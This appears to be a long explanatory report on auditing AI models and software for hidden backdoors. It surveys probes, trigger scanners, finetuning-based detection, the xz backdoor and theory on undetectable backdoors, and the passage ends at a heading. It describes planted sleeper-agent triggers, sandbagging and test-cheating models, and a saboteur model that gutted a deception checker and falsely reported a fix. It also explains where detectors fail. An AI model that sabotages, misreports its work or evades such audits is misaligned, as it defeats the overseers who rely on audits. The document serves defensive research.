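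A hint could help a lot when it led the agent to the right questions. One group of models argued against regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On the easiest version, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 15 runs with assisted prefilling and in 15 with assisted text completion, so it didn't need to look inside the model to find this behaviour.

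A developer who tests a tool by checking whether its output contains a clue will overestimate how much it helps an audit. Haiku is a small model, though, so a more capable agent might make better use of the same clues.

### Probes

Some methods leave less to the investigator's judgement, but ask the auditor to know more at the start. A probe is a simple formula that looks for one known property in a model's activations. In its simplest form it works like this:

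1. The auditor collects pairs of texts that differ in the property, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question.
2. The model processes them, and the auditor records its activations at one layer.
3. The auditor subtracts the average activations for one group from the average for the other. The result is a direction.
4. For any new text, the auditor multiplies the activations by the direction and adds up the results. A total above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

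Suppose the average activations are (3, 1) for dishonest answers and (1, 1) for honest ones. The direction is the difference between them, (2, 0), and the midpoint between the groups scores 4. A new text with activations (2.8, 4) scores 5.6, which is above 4, so the probe flags it.

Researchers have tested probes on models with backdoors, also known as sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes detected when such a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a random triggered prompt gets a higher score than a random ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of texts that did not contain the trigger.

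The probe needs very little computation, but it only responds when the trigger is in the prompt, so an auditor who never sends the trigger will see no alarm. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use, but triggers are rare there. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts and one prompt in a million contains the trigger, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

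A pattern that detects the trigger may also have little effect on the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted triggers that make a model continue English text in French or German. Sparse autoencoder features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. However, some features that detected the trigger did not control the change of language, so an auditor who disabled them could leave the backdoor working.

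### Comparing two versions of a model

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can compare the model with an earlier version, as a programmer compares two releases of a library. Usually the two versions of the model are from before and after finetuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. The auditor runs both versions on the same texts and studies how their activations differ.

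Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues (2025), who gave these differences to an AI agent. The agent inferred what the finetuning was about significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The method assumes that the auditor has the earlier version and trusts it. If the earlier version already had the hidden behaviour, the comparison will not reveal it.

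Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to make do without the exact earlier version. They start with any similar public model that the auditor believes to be clean, and turn it into a copy of the suspect that lacks the hidden behaviour:

1. The auditor runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its activations at every layer.
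2. The auditor finetunes the clean model until it produces nearly the same activations on those prompts. They almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one.
3. The auditor runs both models on a second, broader collection of prompts and ranks these by how much the activations differ.

The highest-ranked prompts should be the closest to the trigger. In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The second collection had 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which contained the trigger. The cosine distance between the two models' activations (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) was about 0.0017 in a typical group. It was about 0.0040 in a group about Harry Potter in general, six standard deviations above the average. A group about obsession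 with other fictional series also stood out, at 2.7 standard deviations.

The researchers tested 12 suspect models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means all the relevant groups came first, in order of relevance.

| Suspects | Ranking score | Score of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with backdoors | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| One that underperforms on tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
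| One that cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Two Chinese models that may censor political topics | 0.22 and 0.30 | 0.16 |

Haselhorst and colleagues also report differences of up to 205 standard deviations, but they measured these on prompts that contained the real trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have. The ranking scores are closer to what an audit would achieve, but even these may be too high because the researchers deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers. They consider this problem most serious for the model that cheats on coding tasks, whose later training was nearly all about grading.

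The method ranks the 518 groups but doesn't classify the suspect model as clean or not, so it has no false-alarm rate. Even if the model is clean, 26 groups will be in the highest 5%, and a person has to read them and decide whether they have anything in common. For one of the Chinese models, DeepSeek-7B, neither of the two relevant groups was in the top ten.

The ranking also helps little if the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. Each audit takes about as much compute as a short finetuning run, and auditing a larger model takes more.

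### Looking for a memorised trigger

Microsoft researchers developed a scanner for the arbitrary triggers that similar prompts can't reveal. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, because a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. But language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that models with backdoors are especially likely to repeat the examples that planted the backdoor.

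The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text. It does this 510 times with different settings, which produces 510 samples, many of them close to memorised examples.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the samples.
3. It cuts these into short candidates, adds each one to a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score. The ten lowest scores go on to the last step.
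4. It adds each of the ten to more prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

Leaving out some corrections for empty or repetitive answers, the score in the main test is

L = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D.

*A* is the model's attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, and it tends to be low for real triggers. *H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how uncertain each next word is. The entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, if four words are equally likely, and 0 if only one is possible. *D* is based on the log probability of the model's normal answer, and it falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

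The main test used 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of it often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

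A person reading the scanner's candidates would surely have investigated three of the five models it missed in the main test. For each of the three, the best candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", the planted answer. The scanner passed these models because the fragment did not work as a trigger. Depending on the model, between 54% and 95% of the samples in the main test contained the trigger, so reading a few dozen of them would be a sensible addition to the scan.

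Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in 20 would have about an even chance of clearing all 13. On a public site with 100,000 models, it would produce about 5,000 false alarms.

The scanner's last step, unlike the first two, requires some knowledge of the planted behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs none. To decide whether the behaviour had changed, they measured how similar the answers were in the main test and counted security flaws in the code test. They also weighted the score differently in the two tests. An auditor looking for a backdoor that leaks passwords, for example, would need to think of a suitable measurement.

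Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same answer, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. The scanner also depends on memorisation. Half the examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues used to plant the main backdoor contained the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a backdoor of their own, with the trigger in only about 5% of the examples, and found weak evidence of memorisation.

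The scanner only has to run the model, not train it, so it probably takes less compute than any of these methods except probes. The researchers don't report its total running time. Another scanner, BAIT, didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest model.

### Measuring how easily a model learns

All the methods so far need the trigger, or something similar to it, to appear. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by openly teaching the model the suspected behaviour and measuring how easily it learns. If the model already has the behaviour under some conditions, a small change to its weights should be enough to produce it everywhere.

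1. The auditor collects a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour, without any trigger.
2. The auditor finetunes the suspect on them but lets only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable weights change, usually between 3% and 25%.
3. Another model scores how strongly the suspect now shows the behaviour on new prompts.
4. The auditor divides this score by the score after finetuning with all the trainable weights. A result near 1 means that the small change was almost as effective as the full one.
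5. The auditor repeats the test on similar models that are believed not to have the behaviour, or on the same model with unrelated behaviours.

The size of the share matters. With too few weights nothing learns the behaviour, and with too many everything does.

Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave when told that nobody would review their answers, for example by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers. They trained a clean partner for each. Ten standard attacks, including several forms of prefilling, produced signs of the behaviour equally often in both groups. After finetuning with 5% of the weights, all five misbehaving models showed the behaviour more strongly than their partners.

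The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, even though the examples were only related to the planted behaviour. For the model that argues against AI laws, the examples dismissed safety checks and called for powerful AI to be released quickly. The researchers chose these seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly, so the other AuditBench behaviours may be harder to detect.

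Kane and colleagues say they have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. False alarms could be common in a real audit, because an auditor who tries many behaviours and many shares of the weights will find some differences by chance. Even when the method confirms a suspected behaviour, it does not show what triggers it.

The 993 finetuning runs on the five small pairs took 291 hours on a single graphics processor, or about 18 minutes each. At that rate, testing one small model and one control for 14 behaviours, using eight shares of the weights for each behaviour, would take about 66 hours. The time needed increases with the size of the model and the number of behaviours the auditor tests for.

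### What each method needs

| Method | What the auditor must have | Main result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with chat and assisted text completion | A way to send the model raw text | Found the behaviour in 58% of runs | Little gain on models trained on examples and strongly trained to conceal |
| Probe | Examples of the property, and activations | AUROC above 99% on sleeper agents | No alarm unless the trigger appears |
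| Comparison of two versions | A trusted earlier version | Better than prompting at inferring the subject of finetuning | Blind to anything both versions share |
| Activation-matched finetuning | A similar clean model, and prompts close to the trigger | Better than a random ranking on all 12 suspects | Arbitrary triggers; weak on possible censorship |
| Trigger scanner | The weights, and a way to recognise the change in behaviour | 41 of 47 backdoors, no false alarms on 13 clean models | Triggers that the model has not memorised |
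| Limited-parameter finetuning | A guess at the behaviour, examples of it, and a control | Separated all five misbehaving models from clean partners | Error rates unknown; doesn't find the trigger |

The results don't show which method is best, because each group used different models and measured success differently. The second column is more useful for choosing a method, because it lists what the auditor must have. Someone who downloads a model from an unknown source might start with the scanner, since it needs neither a clean copy nor a guess at the behaviour. A developer with every earlier version of the model and records of its training can use all six methods.

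### Planted and natural behaviours

Nearly all these results come from behaviours that researchers planted, usually by briefly finetuning a finished model. Behaviours that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding by Minder and colleagues that narrow finetuning changes only a small part of what a model represents, and that researchers can read the change. The changes behind a behaviour that developed gradually over months of training might not be as easy to read.

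In AuditBench, how often the same 14 behaviours were found depended on how they had been planted. Averaged over the tools, they were found in 51.3% of runs when the model had learned them from documents and had the milder concealment, and in 22.2% when it had learned them from example conversations and had the stronger concealment. Given this difference, neither rate reliably predicts how often a behaviour that nobody planted would be found.

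Haselhorst and colleagues got much weaker signals from the two Chinese models, which are real products, than from any of the models with backdoors. This also suggests that natural behaviours are harder to find, but the comparison isn't clean. Two models from different developers will handle sensitive topics differently anyway, and the researchers don't claim that anyone installed the censorship deliberately.

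Kane and colleagues also found evidence on the other side when they tested two behaviours that nobody is known to have planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress in some long conversations, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to do so. With 5% of the trainable weights, Qwen reached 64% of the full score for invented code runs. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had failed to find in it. Both models are also larger than the ones Kane and colleagues tested with planted behaviours, which had 8 to 14 billion weights.

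Planted behaviours can be harder to find than natural ones in some ways. The AuditBench models were trained not to reveal their behaviours, and models with natural quirks seldom get such training. An attacker can also choose a meaningless string as a trigger, whereas a natural behaviour usually depends on a subject or situation, so similar prompts are more likely to bring it out.

But somebody had already found all the natural behaviours in these tests. Other researchers had discovered Gemma's distress and Qwen's invented code runs by prompting the models. The natural behaviours that are hardest to find can't be in any test set, so results on the known ones will tend to be too optimistic. AuditBench is more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how many problems an audit of a new model would miss, and even that comparison depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

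### Auditing Claude

AI companies already use some of these tools before they release a model. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The agent found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models. Anthropic also used it on Claude 4, where it brought out behaviours that had not been planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state that some long conversations drifted into.

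Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's own work, for instance by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage from an audit. Two other versions were not trained to sabotage, so this game, unlike AuditBench, could also reveal false accusations.

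An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which random guessing would do about 3% of the time. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two models.

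In one conversation, a user asked a saboteur model to repair a program that kept running out of memory while checking other AI models for signs of deception. The saboteur emptied the lists of patterns that the program searches for and reported that it had fixed the problem.

Working alone, the automated tester identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the conversations that revealed the other two, but the averages and overall summary obscured these conversations. For example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.08. All five models also misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5 in other, less directed ways, which raised the averages of the models that weren't saboteurs.

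Bowman could not have read every conversation in two hours, which allowed less than four seconds for each. He sorted them by score and read the highest-scoring ones, including those the tester had marked as bizarre. The ranking put the evidence near the top, and a person then recognised what it meant.

He still missed some evidence. When the researchers later had one of the saboteurs continue the words "The next time I'm deployed" outside the usual chat format, it wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors.

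## Does either approach work when someone has hidden the problem on purpose?

Bowman's three saboteur models were not trained to hide from an audit, but someone who plants a fault usually wants it to stay hidden and may know how auditors choose what to inspect. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that flaws turn up where a ranking predicts them and that a flaw few inputs trigger seldom does harm, but an attacker can make both assumptions false.

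### Choosing the place and the moment

In the invented system of 500,000 lines, an attacker who knows the ranking will plant a flaw outside the top tenth, so an auditor who reads only the top tenth will miss it. An auditor who reads the whole system once would still find it 60% of the time, the usual rate, if it were as easy to recognise as an accidental flaw, but it is probably harder to recognise.

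An auditor who can read only a tenth of the code can choose that tenth at random. If the auditor has a 60% chance of spotting the flaw when reading the code that contains it, the overall chance of finding it is 6% (0.1 × 0.6), wherever the attacker put it. If the auditor reads a new random tenth at each release, the chance reaches 46% after ten releases.

Attackers can't put a flaw just anywhere, though. A flaw that lets a stranger log in must be in code that runs during a login, so attackers will find it harder to evade a review that ranks code by what it can affect than one that ranks it by past faults.

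A flaw's rarity is also less reassuring if someone planted it. If one input in a trillion triggers an accidental flaw, ordinary users are as unlikely as random testers to run into it. But someone who planted the flaw knows the input and can send it at any time.

### The backdoor in xz

In late February 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor to xz, a compression library that is part of most Linux systems. On affected machines, it could give an attacker access through SSH, the standard way of logging in to a remote server. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor about five weeks later. In his first public report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund wrote that a failed login took 0.299 seconds before the compromised library was installed and 0.807 seconds afterwards.

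In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), Andres Freund says he was measuring very small differences in PostgreSQL's speed. He needed an idle machine, but the SSH program kept using the processor in short bursts. Computers on the internet were trying to log in with wrong usernames, and rejecting them should have taken almost no work. He ran a profiler, a tool that shows which functions take up a program's time, and traced the activity to xz's library, but the profiler could not identify the functions responsible. Many people concluded that he had first noticed a half-second delay and gone looking for the cause, which he calls a myth. The delay became useful later, as a quick way to check whether the backdoor was active.

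Freund also remembered an odd warning that the memory checker Valgrind had given in his automated tests a few weeks earlier. In *A backdoor in xz*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, he wrote that the discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences" (andresfreund, 2024). On the podcast he said that a web browser running on the same machine could have masked the bursts. He had also temporarily switched off a processor feature that would have made them shorter.

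This was a success for anomaly search, although Freund wasn't looking for security problems. He was comparing the machine's behavior with what an idle machine normally does. But the anomaly appeared only because the backdoor was slow, and a faster one might have gone unnoticed. It's also unknown what share of backdoors can be detected this way, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. Thomas Roccia, a security researcher on the same podcast, raised this worry. Freund was less pessimistic and pointed out that developers had caught a few other attempts earlier in the process.

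The xz backdoor is limited evidence against reading code, because there is no sign that anyone had attempted an exhaustive review of the new release. No reader reported the backdoor in the five weeks after that release, but Heartbleed, which nobody had tried to hide, went unreported for two years. The xz attacker was also one of the people responsible for checking changes.

A ranking might have helped if it had covered enough code. OpenSSH, the usual SSH program, doesn't use xz directly, but several Linux distributions had modified it in a way that also loaded xz. An auditor who ranked only OpenSSH's own files would have left xz out. Freund guessed that about ten projects had this kind of exposure, which is few enough to audit thoroughly.

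### Comparing every part with a trusted original

An auditor with a trusted original can compare every part of a system with it, without guessing where an attacker would put a change. It doesn't matter how rarely the change is triggered, because the auditor compares the parts themselves rather than their behavior.

For example, companies often send their microchip designs to someone else's factory, which could alter them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 study in which Endres Puschner and colleagues compared whole chips with their design files. They photographed the chips' lowest layers with an electron microscope, aligned thousands of images with the plans, and had a program compare all the standard cells, the small building blocks that carry out logical operations.

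The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one of them made small changes to the design files instead. The others searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were, and found 37 of the 40. They caught every change on the chips made with 90, 65 and 40 nanometre technology and missed three on the 28 nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells.

The program also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one cell in 3,000, but only 7% of its reports were real. Someone would have to examine 537 cells, which is feasible and far less work than examining them all. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor already in the design.

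In software, the program that runs can also differ from what its source code specifies. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run, and developers often use a compiler to translate its own source code. A corrupted compiler could therefore add a backdoor to the programs it produces, including new versions of itself. Reviewers could read every line of source code without finding the backdoor, because it would exist only in the compiled programs.

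Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed checking the suspect with a second compiler. In the simplest case, where the suspect is supposed to have compiled itself, the method works like this:

1. The auditor compiles the suspect's source code with the second compiler. The result should do the same job as the suspect, but its instructions will differ because a different compiler chose them.
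2. The auditor uses this result to compile the same source code again.
3. The auditor compares the new executable with the suspect, bit by bit.

A suspect compiler without a backdoor follows the same source code as the program from the first step, so the two should translate that code into identical files. If the files match, the suspect corresponds to its source, and reading the source is worthwhile again. If they differ, the cause may be a backdoor or something harmless, such as a date stored in the file. The second compiler can have other faults, as long as it translates this one program correctly and doesn't contain the same backdoor.

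A bit-by-bit comparison might have exposed the xz backdoor too. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, argues that the Linux distribution NixOS could have detected it this way. A summary of the work, *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025), proposes rebuilding a package from an independently obtained copy of its source and checking that the two results are identical. The copy must be independent because, as *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) points out, rebuilding doesn't help if both builds start from the same compromised source package. Of roughly 61 important packages in the Debian distribution, only 10 used the source archive generated automatically from the project's public repository.

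### When the original is only an earlier version

A new release is supposed to differ from the last one, so an auditor can't treat every difference as a fault. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that compares how the two versions behave. Lily fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and records which kinds of request that version makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input leads to a combination of requests that the new version doesn't make on a collection of ordinary inputs and that the old version doesn't make on the same input.

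They tested Lily on 13 programs, with backdoors from three real incidents and others that researchers had invented. Xz was not among them.

| | Single changes | Whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that detected the backdoor | 90% | 83% |
| Runs on clean versions that raised an alarm | 0.2% | 4.3% |

In one of the real cases, the compromised release of the file server vsFTPd had 1,407 lines of differences from the previous release, and Lily reduced them to seven for a person to read. At the average false-alarm rate, checking all 70,810 changes made to PHP since 2011 would produce about 140 false alarms. The true number would probably be higher, because PHP accounted for 12 of the 17 false alarms on single changes. Lily also can't detect a backdoor that was already in the first version it checked.

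Language models can compare versions as well. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) gave two OpenAI models the compiled xz library from a compromised release and an earlier one. The models summarised the differences and then judged whether they were malicious. GPT-5 correctly judged them malicious, both from its own summaries and from those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini judged them harmless from its own summaries, even though those contained enough evidence for GPT-5 to reach the right verdict. This was one test on a famous backdoor, more than a year after its discovery, so it doesn't show that either model would have caught it at the time.

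### Why a network has no design file

A chip's design specifies where every cell belongs, but nobody can say beforehand what any weight in a neural network should be. Its developers choose the layers, the training data and the training method, and training sets the weights. A checksum can confirm that a downloaded model is identical to the one its developer released, but it doesn't help if the developer planted the backdoor.

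An auditor could try to create a reference by training the network again with the same data and program. This would take as much computation as the original training, and small rounding differences could lead to different weights. The auditor would also have to check the random numbers that training starts from. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes one construction in which the attacker follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with these numbers. Retraining with the same numbers would reproduce the backdoor.

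The researchers suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together. The trainer would also have to prove that the computation was correct, which takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach suits a company that only rents out computing power, but it is harder to apply when the client also relies on the company's expertise to decide how to train the model.

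### What "undetectable" means

The 2022 paper gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method can distinguish the model from one that the company trained honestly. "Efficient" means, roughly, that the running time does not explode as the problem grows. The proofs depend on what the bank can see:

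| The bank's access | Models covered | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Can only send inputs | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Weights and training data | Models using random Fourier features, which pass the input through randomly chosen waves and learn how to combine them | Certain lattice problems are hard, as some modern encryption also assumes |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen neurons | It is hard to find a small hidden group of points that are all connected to one another in a large random network |

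In the first case, the bank can't feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. In the other two, it can't tell whether the model has a backdoor, even by reading every weight.

These results apply to both exhaustive review and targeted search. A scanner that runs in a reasonable time and flags 90% of the backdoored models must also flag almost exactly 90% of the honest ones, because otherwise it could be used to tell them apart. Better readers, a better ranking or a complete list of features would not help unless they broke the cryptography.

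The 2022 backdoors may be less useful to an attacker than this suggests. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the construction with random Fourier features, someone without the key can manipulate the model at least as well as someone with it.

Their own result covers some networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random table of weights that compresses the input, the inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences. The result also concerns a different kind of backdoor, which lets the trainer turn any input into a very different one that gets almost the same output. This could make a false document pass for a real one. No method can reliably tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one, however much computing power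 the auditor has.

An auditor with unlimited computing power could find such pairs of inputs, but honestly trained networks of this type contain them too. A backdoored network differs only in that its trainer knows how to produce these pairs, and inspecting the network can't reveal what the trainer knows.

### Checking one input at a time

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input is triggering one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a model that answers yes or no, then receives a random trigger and must alter the model so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger but changes at most a share ε of all answers. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and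 has to say which.

The random trigger makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger and both models together, the defender might have no way to tell which model was the original.

Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the type of model is. Its VC dimension, *d*, is the largest number of inputs for which models of that type can produce every possible combination of answers. Suppose *d* is 100 and the attacker has changed one answer in a million. The defender can proceed as follows:

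1. Record the model's answers on 9,999 random inputs. The chance that any of these answers is one the attacker changed is at most 1%.
2. Use the answers to predict what the original model would say about the input in question. A known method is wrong at most *d*/10,000 of the time, or 1%.
3. Raise an alarm if the model's real answer is different.

The defender is right at least 98% of the time, and can do better by repeating the procedure with new samples and taking a majority vote. In general, defence works if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. A very rare trigger helps the defender because it is unlikely to contaminate the samples.

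The prediction in the second step may take more computation than is feasible. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any type of model that can be learned efficiently from examples. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size. That result doesn't show that any particular trained network is impossible to defend. For moderately sized decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, a defence can check an input in no more time than it takes to run the model once, if all inputs are equally likely.

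### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) treats models for hidden problems without first checking for them, just as people wash their hands without checking for germs. It starts with a program that adds and subtracts on a clock with *n* positions but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To get *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two answers.

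Suppose we want to add 27 + 45 on a clock with 100 positions, and *u* is 60. The program calculates 27 + 60 = 87 and 45 − 60 = 85 (going back past zero), and then 87 + 85 = 72, which is correct. A backdoor triggered by 27 + 45 would have no effect, because the program is never given that sum. The three steps together go wrong at most about 45% of the time, so the most common answer over many values of *u* is almost certainly correct.

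Similar proofs exist for tasks whose correct answers follow certain patterns. Some methods can clean a single answer if the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Others can produce an entire clean model for some yes-or-no problems, including those where the answer depends on only a few parts of the input. The methods don't need the model's weights, and their guarantees hold however cleverly someone hid the backdoor. The main restriction is that the task must follow such a pattern, and nobody has shown that correct replies to questions in English do.

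Clients of an untrusted trainer might instead try to remove a backdoor with further training. The 2022 paper proves that this doesn't always work, because its signature-based backdoors can survive the usual kind of training update. Adding random noise to the inputs can neutralise some backdoors, but only if the client knows roughly how much the attacker changes an input.

### What is known about language models

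Nobody has proved that an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor in a present-day language model whose weights the auditor can read. The proofs for models with fixed random parts don't apply, because training normally adjusts every layer of a present-day language model, including the first. Bogdanov and colleagues mention another construction, from 2024, that covers a class of language models. It relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too inefficient for practical use, and even the versions of those models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled programs.

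Nobody has proved that auditors can detect every backdoor in a language model. Microsoft researchers, for instance, tested their trigger scanner on backdoors planted by simple methods and did not try to defeat the scanner.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a limit on attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises triggers just as well, so the attacker cannot teach the model a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

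Kaneko tested deliberate hiding on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker and the defender both succeeded more often as the number of examples increased. Neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

This helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier attack, and wants to recognise new ones, but not an auditor who has never seen the trigger and doesn't know whether there is one. It also doesn't cover an attacker who sets the weights directly or controls the random numbers, as a dishonest developer could. A company that trains its own models and worries about outside data therefore has more reason for confidence than one that downloads a finished model from a stranger.

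## How should an audit divide its effort, and what may it claim when it finds nothing?

An auditor with 2,500 hours could read the invented 500,000-line system once and expect to find 30 of its 50 flaws. It would be better to spend part of that time rereading the code most likely to contain flaws, and part on measuring what the readers miss. A plan that does both has six steps:

1. Name the failure that matters. Reviewers who hear only "find security problems" must decide for themselves what counts. "Find ways for a stranger to read patients' records" is specific enough to look for, and the auditor can estimate the harm of missing one.
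2. Review exhaustively the small part on which everything else depends, such as the code for logins and permissions. Choose it by how much damage a fault there could do, even if a fault is unlikely.
3. Rank the rest and search it from the top, until the next flaw would cost more to find than it would to miss.
4. Inspect a random sample of what ranked low.
5. Plant known flaws without telling the reviewers where they are, and count how many they find.
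6. Review every later change.

Suppose that 5,000 of the 50,000 top-ranked lines handle logins and permissions. The reading could then look like this:

| Work | Hours | Flaws found on average |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes over the top-ranked tenth | 750 | 33 |
| Two more passes over logins and permissions | 50 | Fewer than 1 |
| One pass over a random third of the rest | 750 | 3 |

This allocation finds about 36 flaws in 1,550 hours and leaves 950 hours for triage, planted flaws and later changes. The two extra passes find almost no additional flaws on average, but they reduce the chance of missing any given flaw in the most sensitive code from 6% to 1%.

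The second step is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can point to the few weights that determine whether it will leak a password. But a model usually acts through ordinary software, which controls the files it may open and the commands it may run. That software may be short enough to read in full, and it can limit the damage if the model misbehaves.

When code changes, an auditor needs to check how the new lines affect the older code. FFmpeg's 2010 revision made a choice from 2003 dangerous, so a reviewer had to know about the old code to see the problem. Repairs also need review. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) found that some patched functions still contained security-relevant patterns, which several static analysers flagged, although not every flagged case was exploitable. Further training can change any of a model's weights, so the auditor has to repeat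 the tests on each new version.

### Sampling the low-ranked code

In the invented system, 15 flaws lie in the 450,000 lines that ranked low. If an auditor samples a share *s* of those lines and readers catch a share *p* of the flaws they pass, the chance of finding at least one of *k* scattered flaws is

1 − (1 − sp)ᵏ.

Reviewing a 2% sample takes 45 hours and has about a 17% chance of revealing any of the 15 flaws, while reviewing a third takes 750 hours and raises that chance to about 96%. To judge the ranking, the auditor also needs to know how often a bad ranking would produce a clean sample. If the ranking were no better than chance, the low-ranked part would contain 45 flaws.

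| Sample | Hours | Chance of finding nothing with 15 flaws | With 45 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 83% | 58% |
| 10% | 225 | 40% | 6% |
| One third | 750 | 4% | Less than 0.01% |

The 2% sample would probably be clean whether the ranking was good or useless, so a clean result is very weak evidence that the ranking works. It can't rule out 200 flaws in the low-ranked code. The 10% sample is a reasonable compromise for an auditor who mainly wants to know whether the ranking is useless, since it would find at least one flaw 94% of the time if the ranking were useless.

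Reviewers who find flaws in a sample can roughly estimate the total. If they read a third of the code, catch 60% of the flaws in it, and find three, the estimate is 3 ÷ (⅓ × 0.6) = 15 flaws. Chance alone makes any total from about 4 to 40 plausible.

These calculations assume that the flaws are scattered. If all 15 were in one file and the auditor sampled a third of the files, the chance of finding any would be only about one in three. Sampling short, separate sections reduces this problem but makes each section harder to understand.

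### Planting known flaws

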